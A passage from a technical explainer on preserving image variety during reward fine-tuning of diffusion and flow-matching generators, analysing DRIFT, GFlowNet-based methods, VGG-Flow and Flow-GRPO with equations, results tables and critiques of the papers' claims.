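**Reward.** Each image gets a bonus for its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group. Liu and colleagues derive the bonus from potential-based reward shaping, a technique that adds rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. A denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ earns

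$$\gamma\,d(x_{t-1})-d(x_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. When the program adds up the discounted bonuses, the terms for all the half-finished images cancel. Liu and colleagues set the diversity of the starting noise to zero, which leaves only $\gamma^T d(x_0)$, so the program never has to compare noisy images.

They also prove that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this can't be true of the bonus they use. For a process that ends, the theorem requires the potential to have the same value at every possible end point. Here the end point is the finished picture, and its potential is its distance from the other pictures, which varies between pictures. The bonus can therefore change which picture training favours, as it did for the four foxes at a weight above 0.6. It has to do this to reduce the collapse, because the collapse would remain if the optimum stayed the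 same.

### How DRIFT balances reward and variety

GRPO normally turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. DRIFT does this separately for the reward and the bonus, then adds the two advantages with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6 on the bonus. The same weight can then work for reward models with different scales.

For the four foxes, the rewards give each of the three similar ones an advantage of 0.58 and the different one −1.73. The bonuses give the same values with opposite signs. With a bonus weight of 0.5, the different fox's total advantage is −0.87, so training still makes it less likely, but half as strongly as without the bonus.

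The threshold weight is now 1, whatever the size of the reward gap. If the different fox scored 0.79 instead of 0.60, its advantage would still be −1.73. Without the normalization, a weight above 0.03 would have been enough to favour it. Separate normalization makes the weight easier to choose, but it removes the distinction between trivial and large differences in reward. If a generator drew only two kinds of picture, a weight below 1 would slow the collapse without stopping it. Real groups are more complicated, and Liu and colleagues claim only to reduce collapse.

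They found that a very large weight kept the main reward from converging, while a very small one preserved too little variety.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on PickScore and HPSv2 in separate runs, then made 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The table shows the PickScore results, with the reward rescaled from 0 to 1. Recall measures how well the tuned model's images cover the base model's.

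| Generator | Method | Reward | DreamSim variety | CLIP variety | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| | GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| | GRPO with KL | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| | DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 72.7 |
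| | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 36.2 |
| | GRPO with KL | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 39.1 |
| | DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 44.0 |

DRIFT beats both versions of GRPO on reward and on every measure of variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO lost about half of the base model's DreamSim variety, while DRIFT lost about a quarter. DRIFT's lead is smaller on the other measures, which are more independent because DRIFT trains on DreamSim. Even CLIP variety isn't fully independent, because DreamSim is partly built from CLIP features. The Vendi scores must come from images pooled over prompts, because 40 images of one prompt can't score above 40. The scores therefore partly reflect differences between prompts.

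Surprisingly, a reward for variety also raised PickScore. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so it has little to learn from once the images in a group are nearly identical. The variety reward probably helped by preserving those differences for longer.

The comparison with a KL penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues used a single KL weight of 0.001, and the optimum at such a low weight is usually close to total collapse. They also measured quality only by the reward they trained on, so a model that had learned to exploit PickScore would look like an improvement. They list the same random seed for every run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

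The paper's headline claim is that DRIFT gives 4% to 81% more variety than its competitors at matched reward, and 14% to 56% more reward at matched variety. But these figures are averages from a table in which DRIFT is usually ahead on both, so the models aren't matched on either. The 81% is for recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where DRIFT covers 17% of the base model's images and its competitors cover 10% on average, so all of them have lost most of the original coverage by this measure. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports quite different gains for an earlier version of the paper, of 9% to 43% in variety and 60% to 66% in reward.

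On larger sets of 100 and 200 prompts, DRIFT still outperformed its competitors, with average gains of 35% in variety and 21% in reward. As measured by FID, its images were slightly further from the base model's than its competitors' images were on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but closer on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Which change matters most?

Liu and colleagues also tested every combination of the three changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore. The table shows the percentage gains.

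| Changes | DreamSim variety | CLIP variety | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt noise | 9 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Similar images | 24 | 29 | 7 | 8 | 46 |
| Diversity bonus | 50 | 29 | 49 | 22 | 55 |
| Prompt noise and similar images | 30 | 31 | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Prompt noise and bonus | 60 | 51 | 26 | 18 | 81 |
| Similar images and bonus | 65 | 59 | 49 | 28 | 80 |
| All three | 84 | 87 | 50 | 31 | 127 |

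The diversity bonus helps more than any other single change. Its gains match DRIFT's lead over GRPO in the previous table to two decimal places on all five measures, so the "DRIFT" model in the main Stable Diffusion 1.5 comparison with PickScore seems to be GRPO with only the bonus added. If so, that comparison directly tests the effect of rewarding variety.

The rows of this table probably don't share a baseline. A 127% gain over GRPO's reward of 0.59 would give 1.35, but the scale ends at 1. Liu and colleagues may have compared the full method with an earlier GRPO checkpoint that had similar variety but lower reward. The table is therefore more reliable for ranking the individual changes than for judging the size of the combined gain.

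The benefit of training on similar images doesn't come just from generating more images. In a separate test, training on all 16 images per prompt gave a DreamSim variety of 0.47 and a reward of 0.54, while training on only the eight most similar ones gave a variety of 0.58 and a reward of 0.73. The selection made each round 28% slower than ordinary training on eight images.

### Different faces in one picture

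DisCo, a method that Liu, He and Li describe in their survey, rewards a narrower kind of variety. Generators often give the people in a picture nearly the same face. DisCo compares every pair of faces in the picture and penalizes close matches. On a test set of pictures with several people, it scored 98.6% for unique faces, compared with less than 50% for the baseline.

This is variety within a single image, so each image still has a fixed score. A model that generated the same four distinct people from every seed could get the maximum score.

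### How a generator can game a variety reward

The easiest way for an image to differ from the other foxes may be to show something else. Suppose the odd picture in the group of four is a bus, with a reward of 0.3 and a distance of 1.2 from each fox. Without separate normalization, training favours the bus at any weight above 0.68. The threshold for the different fox was 0.6, so training favours that fox but not the bus only in the narrow range between 0.6 and 0.68. Artefacts and noise can have the same effect, since a badly flawed image may be far from all the others in feature space.

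Liu and colleagues therefore cap the bonus. In the example, a cap of 0.7 leaves the different fox's bonus at 0.6 but cuts the bus's from 1.2 to 0.7. Training then favours the bus only at a weight above 2.1. DRIFT itself uses a cap of 1.0. The average squared distance between the base model's images is about 0.75, so the cap affects only images that are unusually far from the rest.

However, normalizing the bonus separately can undo the cap. When the group has only two distinct bonus values, the odd picture's bonus becomes 1.73 whether it is a fox or a bus, with or without a cap. In larger and more varied groups, the cap still keeps one extreme image from dominating the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found that the cap mainly made training more stable and had less effect on the final result.

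Other designs change which images get the bonus. Miao and colleagues use reference photographs, so a bus is penalized unless the photographs contain buses. DiverseGRPO sorts a group's images into clusters and gives a larger bonus to images in small clusters, so a bus alone in its cluster gets no larger bonus than an unusual fox alone in its cluster. GARDO uses variety to reweight the advantages instead of adding a separate bonus. The features used to measure variety also matter. DreamSim makes it harder to get a bonus by changing only texture or contrast than LPIPS or pixel distance does. But it compares only images, so it doesn't measure whether an unusual picture still fits the prompt. The main reward has to measure that, and the aesthetic predictor can't.

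## Can a model be trained to sample in proportion to reward?

A variety bonus needs a distance measure and a weight, and a generator can exploit a bad choice of either. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) need no distance measure, because they are trained to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. Two fox images with equal rewards should then appear equally often, and one with half their reward should appear half as often.

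How much variety this keeps depends on what counts as the reward. If a model drew the four kinds of fox from the earlier example in proportion to their raw scores of 5.0 to 6.0, it would draw 28% oil paintings and 23% photographs. That is a varied mix, but its average score is only 5.45. Researchers who tune image generators therefore use an exponential,

$$R(x_0)=e^{k\,r(x_0)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and they choose the multiplier $k$. At $k=10$, oil paintings already make up 99%. "In proportion to reward" can therefore describe anything from a nearly even mix to a nearly total collapse.

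### Flow through a network

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps. Each partly built object is a state. The forward policy $P_F(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$ is the probability of the reverse move, and it divides the credit for $s'$ among the states that could have led to it. The flow $F(s)$ is like the amount of water passing through state $s$ if water entered at a single source and drained out through the finished objects, each draining an amount equal to its reward.

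The three quantities fit together if every step satisfies the detailed balance condition:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s'\mid s)=F(s')\,P_B(s\mid s').$$

Both sides measure the water in the pipe from $s$ to $s'$.

Suppose a program first draws sketch A or sketch B. Sketch A can become a photograph with reward 2 or an oil painting with reward 6, and sketch B can only become the same oil painting. Let the backward policy credit each sketch with half of the oil painting. The flows then follow from the end backwards:

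1. The oil painting sends 3 units back to A and 3 to B, and the photograph sends 2 to A.
2. So $F(A)=5$ and $F(B)=3$, and 8 units enter at the source.
3. The forward policy picks A with probability 5/8 and then turns it into the oil painting with probability 3/5. It picks B with probability 3/8.

The program draws the oil painting with probability $3/8+3/8=3/4$ and the photograph with probability $1/4$, in proportion to their rewards of 6 and 2. Any other way of dividing the credit gives the same proportions.

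*Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) argues that a GFlowNet preserves every kind of outcome that earns a reward, because flow conservation gives each viable path a probability above zero. But that probability can be tiny, as it can in the similar proof for the KL penalty. For photographs of foxes at $k=10$, it is about one in 22,000.

### Denoising as a flow network

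In *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*, a team at Apple, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), applied this framework to Stable Diffusion. The states are the noisy images, together with the prompt and the step number. The forward policy is the denoising step $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$. The backward policy is the noising step $q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$, which adds a little Gaussian noise and stays fixed during tuning. The condition becomes

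$$F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}),\qquad F(x_0)=R(x_0).$$

If this holds at every step, the finished images follow the reward:

1. Multiply the conditions for all $T$ steps. Every flow between the two ends appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves
$$F(x_T)\prod_t p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=R(x_0)\prod_t q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$
2. The noising process turns every image into the same Gaussian noise. The flow at the starting noise is therefore the total reward $Z$ times the Gaussian density, or $F(x_T)=Z\,p(x_T)$.
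3. The left side is now $Z$ times the probability of a whole route from noise to picture. Add up all the routes that end at $x_0$. The noising probabilities add up to 1, so $Z\,p_\theta(x_0)=R(x_0)$.

The program never has to compute the sum in step 3, because the condition involves only single steps. However, the proof requires that the condition can hold. A denoising step is a Gaussian of fixed width, which can match the right-hand side only if $\log F$ is close to a straight line across that width. A large $k$ makes $F$ steeper and more curved, so the match gets worse.

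### Putting the base model into the target

The target $e^{kr}$ depends only on the reward, so a nonsense array gets as much weight as a good picture of a fox if the reward model scores them equally. If the score also has a lowest possible value, as a similarity score like HPSv2 does, the total of $e^{kr}$ over all possible arrays is infinite, and no distribution is proportional to it.

The remedy is to divide the tuned model's condition by the base model's. The noising step is the same in both, so it cancels:

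$$\tilde F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\tilde F(x_{t-1})\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t),\qquad \tilde F(x_0)=e^{k\,r(x_0)}.$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the ratio of the two models' flows. Multiplying over all the steps now gives $p_\theta(x_0)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{k\,r(x_0)}$, which is the tilted distribution for a KL weight of $1/k$. The papers call this the residual form. $\tilde F(x_t)$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over all the pictures the base model could still make from $x_t$. The soft value in Kang and colleagues' method summarizes the same quantity.

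GFlowNets are also closely related to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for keeping its choices unpredictable. In its plain form, this method makes each *route*'s probability proportional to its reward, so a picture that can be reached by two routes counts twice. In the example with two sketches, the oil painting would get 86% instead of 75%. In *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) restate a proof that adding a reward of $\log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})/k$ at each step removes the double counting and gives exactly the GFlowNet's solution. Replacing $\log q$ with $\log p_{\text{base}}$ turns the objective into the one DPOK maximizes, which is the reward minus a KL penalty summed over denoising steps.

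A residual GFlowNet and a KL-penalized policy gradient therefore have the same optimum, so any difference between them must come from how training approaches that optimum. Both also have the bias in the starting noise, because the residual condition can hold everywhere only if $\tilde F(x_T)$ is the same for every $x_T$.

### DAG: balancing single steps

The Apple team call their method diffusion alignment with GFlowNets (DAG). It trains two networks, the generator and a smaller one that estimates the flow. The first version, DAG-DB, takes the logarithm of both sides of the detailed balance condition and minimizes the squared difference between them. It needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be a black box such as file size.

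The flow network is hard to train because it has to evaluate partly denoised images. DAG makes this easier by writing the flow as a learned correction times the reward of the predicted clean image, $R(\hat x_0(x_t))$. Without this prediction, training on the aesthetic score made little progress.

The second version, DAG-KL, updates the generator with a policy gradient. For each denoising step it computes

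$$b=\log\frac{F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})},$$

which is positive if the generator takes this step more often than the flow calls for, and it uses $-b$ where DDPO would use the image's adjusted score. On images from the current model, both versions push the weights in the same average direction. DAG-KL also clips the updates as DDPO does.

Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 rounds of 512 images with $k=100$. The table shows DDPO's last checkpoint and the earliest DAG checkpoint with a higher reward. Higher is better for every metric.

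| Trained reward | Measure | DDPO | DAG-DB | DAG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small files | Reward | −44.7 | −37.2 | −34.7 |
| | Variety | 27.3 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Large files | Reward | 197.8 | 294.7 | 218.9 |
| | Variety | 25.7 | 35.3 | 27.7 |
| Aesthetic score | Reward | 6.33 | 6.63 | 6.50 |
| | Variety | 13.6 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| ImageReward | Reward | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | Variety | 26.0 | 44.9 | 30.4 |
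| HPSv2 | Reward | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | Variety | 19.5 | 18.0 | 21.9 |

DAG has the higher reward in every comparison and more variety in most. However, the gain in variety is tiny on the aesthetic score, and DAG-DB is less varied than DDPO on HPSv2. DAG also learned faster. At the end of training, both versions of DAG had an aesthetic score of 7.66, compared with 6.32 for DDPO and 6.19 for DPOK. Variety was measured at the earlier checkpoints, so the figures don't show how much was left at 7.66.

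The Apple team measured variety in an unusual way, by computing the FID between two batches of 2,048 images from the same model. This would be zero for any model if the batches were infinitely large, so the score reflects the random difference between two finite batches, which tends to grow with the spread of the images. That may be good enough to rank models, but each batch pools many prompts, so the score is a weak measure of the spread across seeds.

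The target distribution in these runs was proportional to $e^{kr}$, with no factor for the base model's probability. At $k=100$, an image that scores 0.1 higher on the aesthetic reward is 22,000 times as probable, and nothing in the target favours natural pictures over unnatural ones. The results still looked like ordinary pictures, which must have been due to the training procedure. It started from the base model, raised $k$ gradually over the first half of the run, and penalized each update for moving away from the model that had generated the current images.

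A smaller test on tiny photographs shows a clearer benefit. The reward was the probability, according to a classifier, that a picture showed a car, truck, ship or plane. DDPO drew only one particular plane, while DAG drew different kinds of vehicle, and both earned almost the maximum reward. Good pictures of a car and of a plane tie for the top reward. Proportional sampling requires equal rewards to have equal probabilities, so it corrects the drift that Sinha and colleagues found toward one of several tied outcomes.

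### Relative trajectory balance: one equation per route

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, skip the flows at intermediate steps. They multiply the residual conditions together in advance and train on whole routes with the loss

$$\Big(\log Z+\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}-k\,r(x_0)\Big)^2 .$$

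This is called relative trajectory balance (RTB). The implementation either learns $\log Z$ or replaces the square with the variance of the other terms over a batch. PRDP starts from the same equation but fits the differences between pairs of images. The average squared difference between pairs is twice the variance, so RTB and PRDP minimize the same quantity, apart from clipping and other training details.

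To check the method against a known answer, Venkatraman and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in the plane that formed 25 clusters. They then applied a reward that kept nine of the clusters and weighted them differently. RTB came close to the correct distribution, particularly when extra random noise during training made the model explore. Exploration matters because the condition has to hold for every route, including those the model never takes. If a model has dropped a cluster and trains only on its own samples, the mistake can't be detected from those samples.

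In the same test, a policy gradient with a KL penalty got the proportions wrong, but the comparison was unfair. The target was the base distribution times $r$. The policy gradient's objective, as printed, uses $r$ as the reward instead of $\log r$, so its optimum is the base distribution times $e^{r/\beta}$, which in general doesn't match the target for any KL weight $\beta$.

Tests with small images were fairer to the alternatives. Venkatraman and colleagues started from a generator that drew ten kinds of object at random, used a classifier's probability for one kind as the reward, and compared the results with real photographs of that kind. A policy gradient without a penalty earned almost the maximum reward but collapsed, with an FID of 1.77 and a variety of 0.16. RTB had an FID of 0.47 and a variety of 0.24. A policy gradient with a tuned KL penalty was almost as good, at 0.53 and 0.24,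 and the gap in FID was smaller than the variation across the kinds of object, which was about 0.15. The two methods have the same target, so similar results are to be expected.

### The same result from very different targets

A test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward, compared RTB with DPOK and with DPOK without its penalty, which is essentially DDPO. Across several prompts, RTB matched or exceeded DPOK's reward but generally stayed below DDPO's. On average, RTB and DPOK both produced more varied images than DDPO. Each prompt had only one training run.

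Venkatraman and colleagues also varied the reward weight for the prompt "A green colored rabbit". The table's second column converts each setting into the multiplier $k$ of its target. For DPOK, $k$ is the reward weight divided by the KL weight of 0.01. Variety is the average distance between CLIP features.

| Method | Target's multiplier $k$ | ImageReward | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 1 | −0.27 | 0.149 |
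| DPOK | 10 | −0.06 | 0.149 |
| DPOK | 100 | 0.64 | 0.136 |
| DPOK | 1,000 | 1.49 | 0.076 |
| DDPO | unlimited | 1.80 | 0.049 |
| RTB | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.143 |
| RTB | 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.072 |
| RTB | 1 | 1.76 | 0.044 |
| RTB | 10 | 1.57 | 0.069 |

The base model's ImageReward was −0.11. Its variety appears in the paper as 0.597, which is probably a misprint, since DPOK at $k=1$ had hardly changed the model and its variety was 0.149.

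RTB gives no better trade-off between reward and variety than DPOK here. At an ImageReward of about 1.5, the two methods have almost the same variety. At $k=1$, the setting that Venkatraman and colleagues used for all their main runs, RTB gets a lower reward and less variety than DDPO on this prompt.

More surprisingly, RTB at $k=0.1$ and DPOK at $k=1{,}000$ ended with nearly the same results, although DPOK's target has a multiplier 10,000 times larger. At least one of the two models can't be sampling from its target, and a short calculation suggests that it is RTB. As $k$ increases, the average score of the tilted distribution rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores. Raising the average from −0.11 to 0.49 with $k=0.01$ would take a variance of about 60, or a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, but the averages in the whole table span only about 2 points. The target for $k=0.01$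 is almost exactly the base model, where training starts, so correct training should hardly have changed the model.

The images did not follow the stated proportions, perhaps because the program multiplied the reward by some further factor or because noise in training moved the model away from its target.

### Nabla-GFlowNet: matching gradients

DAG and RTB use only the reward's value. Liu, Xiao and colleagues wanted the speed of reward gradients without the collapse that comes with DRaFT. Their method, Nabla-GFlowNet, differentiates the logarithm of the residual condition with respect to the cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The flow $\tilde F(x_t)$ doesn't depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it drops out:

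$$\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)-\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\nabla\log\tilde F(x_{t-1}).$$

Both denoising steps are Gaussians with the same width $s_t$, which turns the condition into a simple rule for their means:

$$\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}}=s_t^2\,\nabla\log\tilde F(x_{t-1}).$$

The tuned model should shift each step toward noisy images that lead to higher rewards. Differentiating with respect to $x_t$ gives a second condition, which is needed because the first trains the generator to follow the flow but doesn't carry information about the reward back to noisier images. If both conditions hold at every step, the model samples from the tilted distribution.

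The method estimates the gradient of the flow as

$$\nabla\log\tilde F(x_t)\approx k\,\gamma_t\,\nabla r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)+g_\phi(x_t).$$

The first term is the reward gradient at the predicted clean image. The factor $\gamma_t$ is 1 for a finished image and shrinks toward zero for noisy ones, where the prediction is unreliable. The network $g_\phi$ learns to correct errors in the first term. Training therefore gets a useful signal at each step without backpropagating through the whole denoising process. It uses only about a tenth of the steps in each denoising trajectory.

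One round on Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 64 images, and the main runs stop after 200 updates. To keep the training stable, each update also carries a penalty,

$$\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon_{\text{previous}}(x_t)\|^2,$$

which compares the model with itself one update earlier. The weight $\lambda$ is 2,000 for the aesthetic score and 5,000 for HPSv2 and ImageReward.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues call the multiplier $k$ the reward temperature, although a higher value sharpens the distribution. In an ablation on the aesthetic score, they set it to 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. Higher values made the reward rise faster but reduced variety and moved the model further from the base model. For the other rewards, they used 10,000 (ImageReward) and 500,000 (HPSv2).

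### Does the variety come from the target?

These multipliers are very large. The paper treats the reward models' scores as $\log R$, so at $k=10{,}000$, if two pictures are otherwise equally likely, a lead of 0.001 points makes one about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times as probable as the other. For HPSv2, the setting corresponds to a KL weight of 0.000002. At 10,000, a kind of picture that the base model draws once in a million images would become more likely than all the others combined if it led them by 0.0014 points. Sampling exactly from the target might still give some variation in fine detail, but it would give almost no variety in kinds of picture unless their scores were within about a thousandth of a point of each other.

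A hidden rescaling in the code could make the effective multiplier smaller, but the paper's formula applies $k$ directly to the gradient of the score. The multiplier was chosen to make the reward gradients outweigh the base model's own, which also suggests that the large values of $k$ are meant to have a large effect.

Researchers often distinguish methods by their targets. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), for example, separates methods that maximize reward, which often collapse, from methods that match the tilted distribution and so preserve diversity. At these multipliers, matching the tilted distribution is nearly the same as maximizing reward. Yet Nabla-GFlowNet kept most of the base model's variety on the aesthetic score, and its ablations suggest that the target was not the reason.

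The temperature ablation is the first sign. At the exact optimum, a lead of 0.001 points would mean odds of 148 to 1 at 5,000 and 22,000 to 1 at 10,000, so all three models should have collapsed and been hard to tell apart. A model partway through training behaves differently. Take the idealized learner from the discussion of KL penalties, multiply its reward by $k$ and give it a penalty of weight 1. After a time $\tau$ it has reached the distribution proportional to

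$$p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{k(1-e^{-\tau})\,r(x)} .$$

Early on, $1-e^{-\tau}$ is about $\tau$, so $k$ works like a learning rate. At $\tau=0.001$, the three settings have reached effective multipliers of 5, 7 and 10. In the fox example, these give 1.9, 1.3 and 1.1 effective kinds, though all three would end at 1.0. Liu, Xiao and colleagues likewise saw faster progress and less variety as $k$ increased.

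The factor $\gamma_t$ provides stronger evidence. In theory, it affects the course of training but not the target, because $g_\phi$ can learn to compensate for any choice of $\gamma_t$. But when Liu, Xiao and colleagues removed it and used the full reward gradient at every step, training went faster and the model lost more variety.

Tests of the second gradient condition suggest something similar. Without this condition, there is no proof of proportional sampling, because nothing links the flow at noisy stages to the reward. Omitting it made almost no difference to reward or variety on the aesthetic score and HPSv2. On ImageReward, omitting it increased reward and reduced variety.

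That leaves the short training, which limits the number of updates, and the penalty, which limits the size of each. Neither changes the target, because the penalty vanishes once the model stops changing. The experiments don't separate their effects, since no reported run continues far beyond 200 updates or varies $\lambda$ alone for a single reward. The model might keep its variety in such a run for some reason other than the target, but nothing in the formula suggests that it would.

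The GFlowNet losses may still find a better path from the base model than DRaFT does, which is useful if training stops early anyway. But it isn't clear that fidelity to the base model is what helps. When Liu, Xiao and colleagues reduced the base model's influence by scaling down its part of the gradient condition, the trade-off between reward and variety improved.

*Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) includes a simpler, two-dimensional test in which a correct target also failed to guarantee variety. Adjoint Matching, which aims for the tilted distribution, produced tightly clustered points. Methods that trained on samples from the desired distribution covered both of its clusters, but nobody has such samples when only a reward model is available.

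### Successors for flow matching

The residual condition compares the probabilities of random denoising steps, so it doesn't apply directly to a flow-matching model that adds no noise during generation. Liu, Xiao and colleagues point out that one can add noise at each step, as Adjoint Matching does, and then use Nabla-GFlowNet as before.

A simpler method is to generate images, weight each one by $e^{kr}$ and retrain the model on the weighted set. One round gives the desired $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{kr}$. But a second round starts from the new model and multiplies by $e^{kr}$ again, so after $n$ rounds the target is $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{nkr}$. In the fox example, a mild $k=1$ makes the model more varied after one round, but after ten rounds 98.6% of its images are oil paintings. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of collapse as particularly severe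 when a model keeps training on its own samples. One remedy it covers, ORW-CFM-W2, adds a penalty for distance from a reference model. A later method, ADRPO, adjusts such a penalty according to each sample's advantage. For language models, *FlowRL* (2025) likewise replaces reward maximization with matching a reward distribution.

The group behind Nabla-GFlowNet took a different route for flow matching. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, keep the noiseless sampler and give up the tilted distribution. Their method, VGG-Flow, minimizes

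$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^1\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt-r(x_0)\Big].$$

The penalty is the squared change in velocity along the path from noise to image. At the optimum, the change at each stage follows the gradient of the best result achievable from there, scaled by $1/\lambda$. VGG-Flow estimates this gradient much as Nabla-GFlowNet does, by adding a learned correction to the reward gradient at a one-step prediction.

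On Stable Diffusion 3, after 400 updates with PickScore as the reward, VGG-Flow and ReFL reached nearly the same score (23.21 and 23.19, up from 21.81). VGG-Flow kept 75% of the base model's DreamSim variety, and ReFL kept 64%. With HPSv2, their scores were again nearly equal, and VGG-Flow kept 82% of the variety while ReFL kept 63%. With the aesthetic score, VGG-Flow kept 96% at a score of 8.24, but ReFL reached a much higher score of 10.0, so the two aren't comparable.

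VGG-Flow's success also suggests that a method can keep variety without proportional sampling. The tilted distribution moves probability from worse pictures to better ones, however different they are. VGG-Flow can't do that, because each starting noise still leads to exactly one picture. Instead, it improves each picture and penalizes the distance moved. If the base model's velocity is ignored, the penalty for moving a picture by a distance $d$ is $\lambda d^2/2$. Suppose a sitting fox scores 0.05 points more than a standing one and lies at distance 2. VGG-Flow then changes standing foxes into sitting ones only if $\lambda$ is below 0.025, so this method, too, loses variety if the penalty is small enough.

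## What happens to variety in group-relative training of flow-matching generators?

VGG-Flow, like ReFL and DRaFT, needs a reward with a gradient. Many useful rewards, such as a program that counts the foxes in a picture or reads the words on a sign, have no gradient. GRPO, like DDPO, needs only the scores. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO from language models to flow-matching generators, and Liu, He and Li count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

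### One round of training

Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, one round goes like this:

1. Generate a group of $G=24$ images and keep all the noisy stages.
2. Score the finished images, which gives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

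4. For each denoising step, compute the ratio $\rho$ of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the image.
5. Update the LoRA weights to increase the average, over all images and steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t .$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. If an image has a positive advantage, the update makes its denoising steps more probable, but raising a step's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ doesn't increase the objective any further. For a negative advantage, the update lowers the ratio, and the limit is $1-\varepsilon$. The last term is the per-step KL penalty from DPOK.

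Every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage, so a step that settles the layout gets as much credit as one that adds texture. Several methods that Liu, He and Li describe are meant to divide the credit better. DenseGRPO predicts the clean image at each step and credits the step with the change in that image's reward. In BranchGRPO, images share their early steps and split later, which cut training time by 55% compared with DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for image generators. But as with HRF, images that split late differ mostly in details.

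### Why the sampler needs noise

The noiseless sampling of flow-matching models causes two problems for GRPO. First, the ratio in step 4 makes no sense for a deterministic denoising step, because only one next image is possible. Second, the images in a group need to differ in ways the model can learn from. Different starting noises produce different images, but tuning can't make a good starting noise more likely. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts all the images in a group from the same noise, so that every difference in reward comes from the denoising steps.

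Flow-GRPO therefore adds noise at each step and strengthens the denoising to compensate, as Adjoint Matching does. A step of length $h$ from time $t$ becomes

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-\frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta ,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise the model believes is in the image, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step is now a Gaussian, so the program can compute both the ratio and the KL penalty.

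The amount of noise is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a=0.7$. The memoryless schedule in Adjoint Matching has the same shape but about twice the strength ($a=\sqrt2\approx1.41$). At its lower strength, Flow-GRPO lacks that schedule's guarantee of producing the tilted distribution. Flow-GRPO generates its final images without noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues chose the noise level by experiment. At $a=0.1$, the images in a group differed too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up training, but raising it to 1.0 gave no further benefit. With much more noise, the images became so bad that they all scored zero and training failed.

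They also used only 10 denoising steps during training, compared with 40 for the final images. The training images had blurred details and drifting colours, but GRPO relies only on which images in a group are better than others. Using 10 steps made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

### Small differences, large advantages

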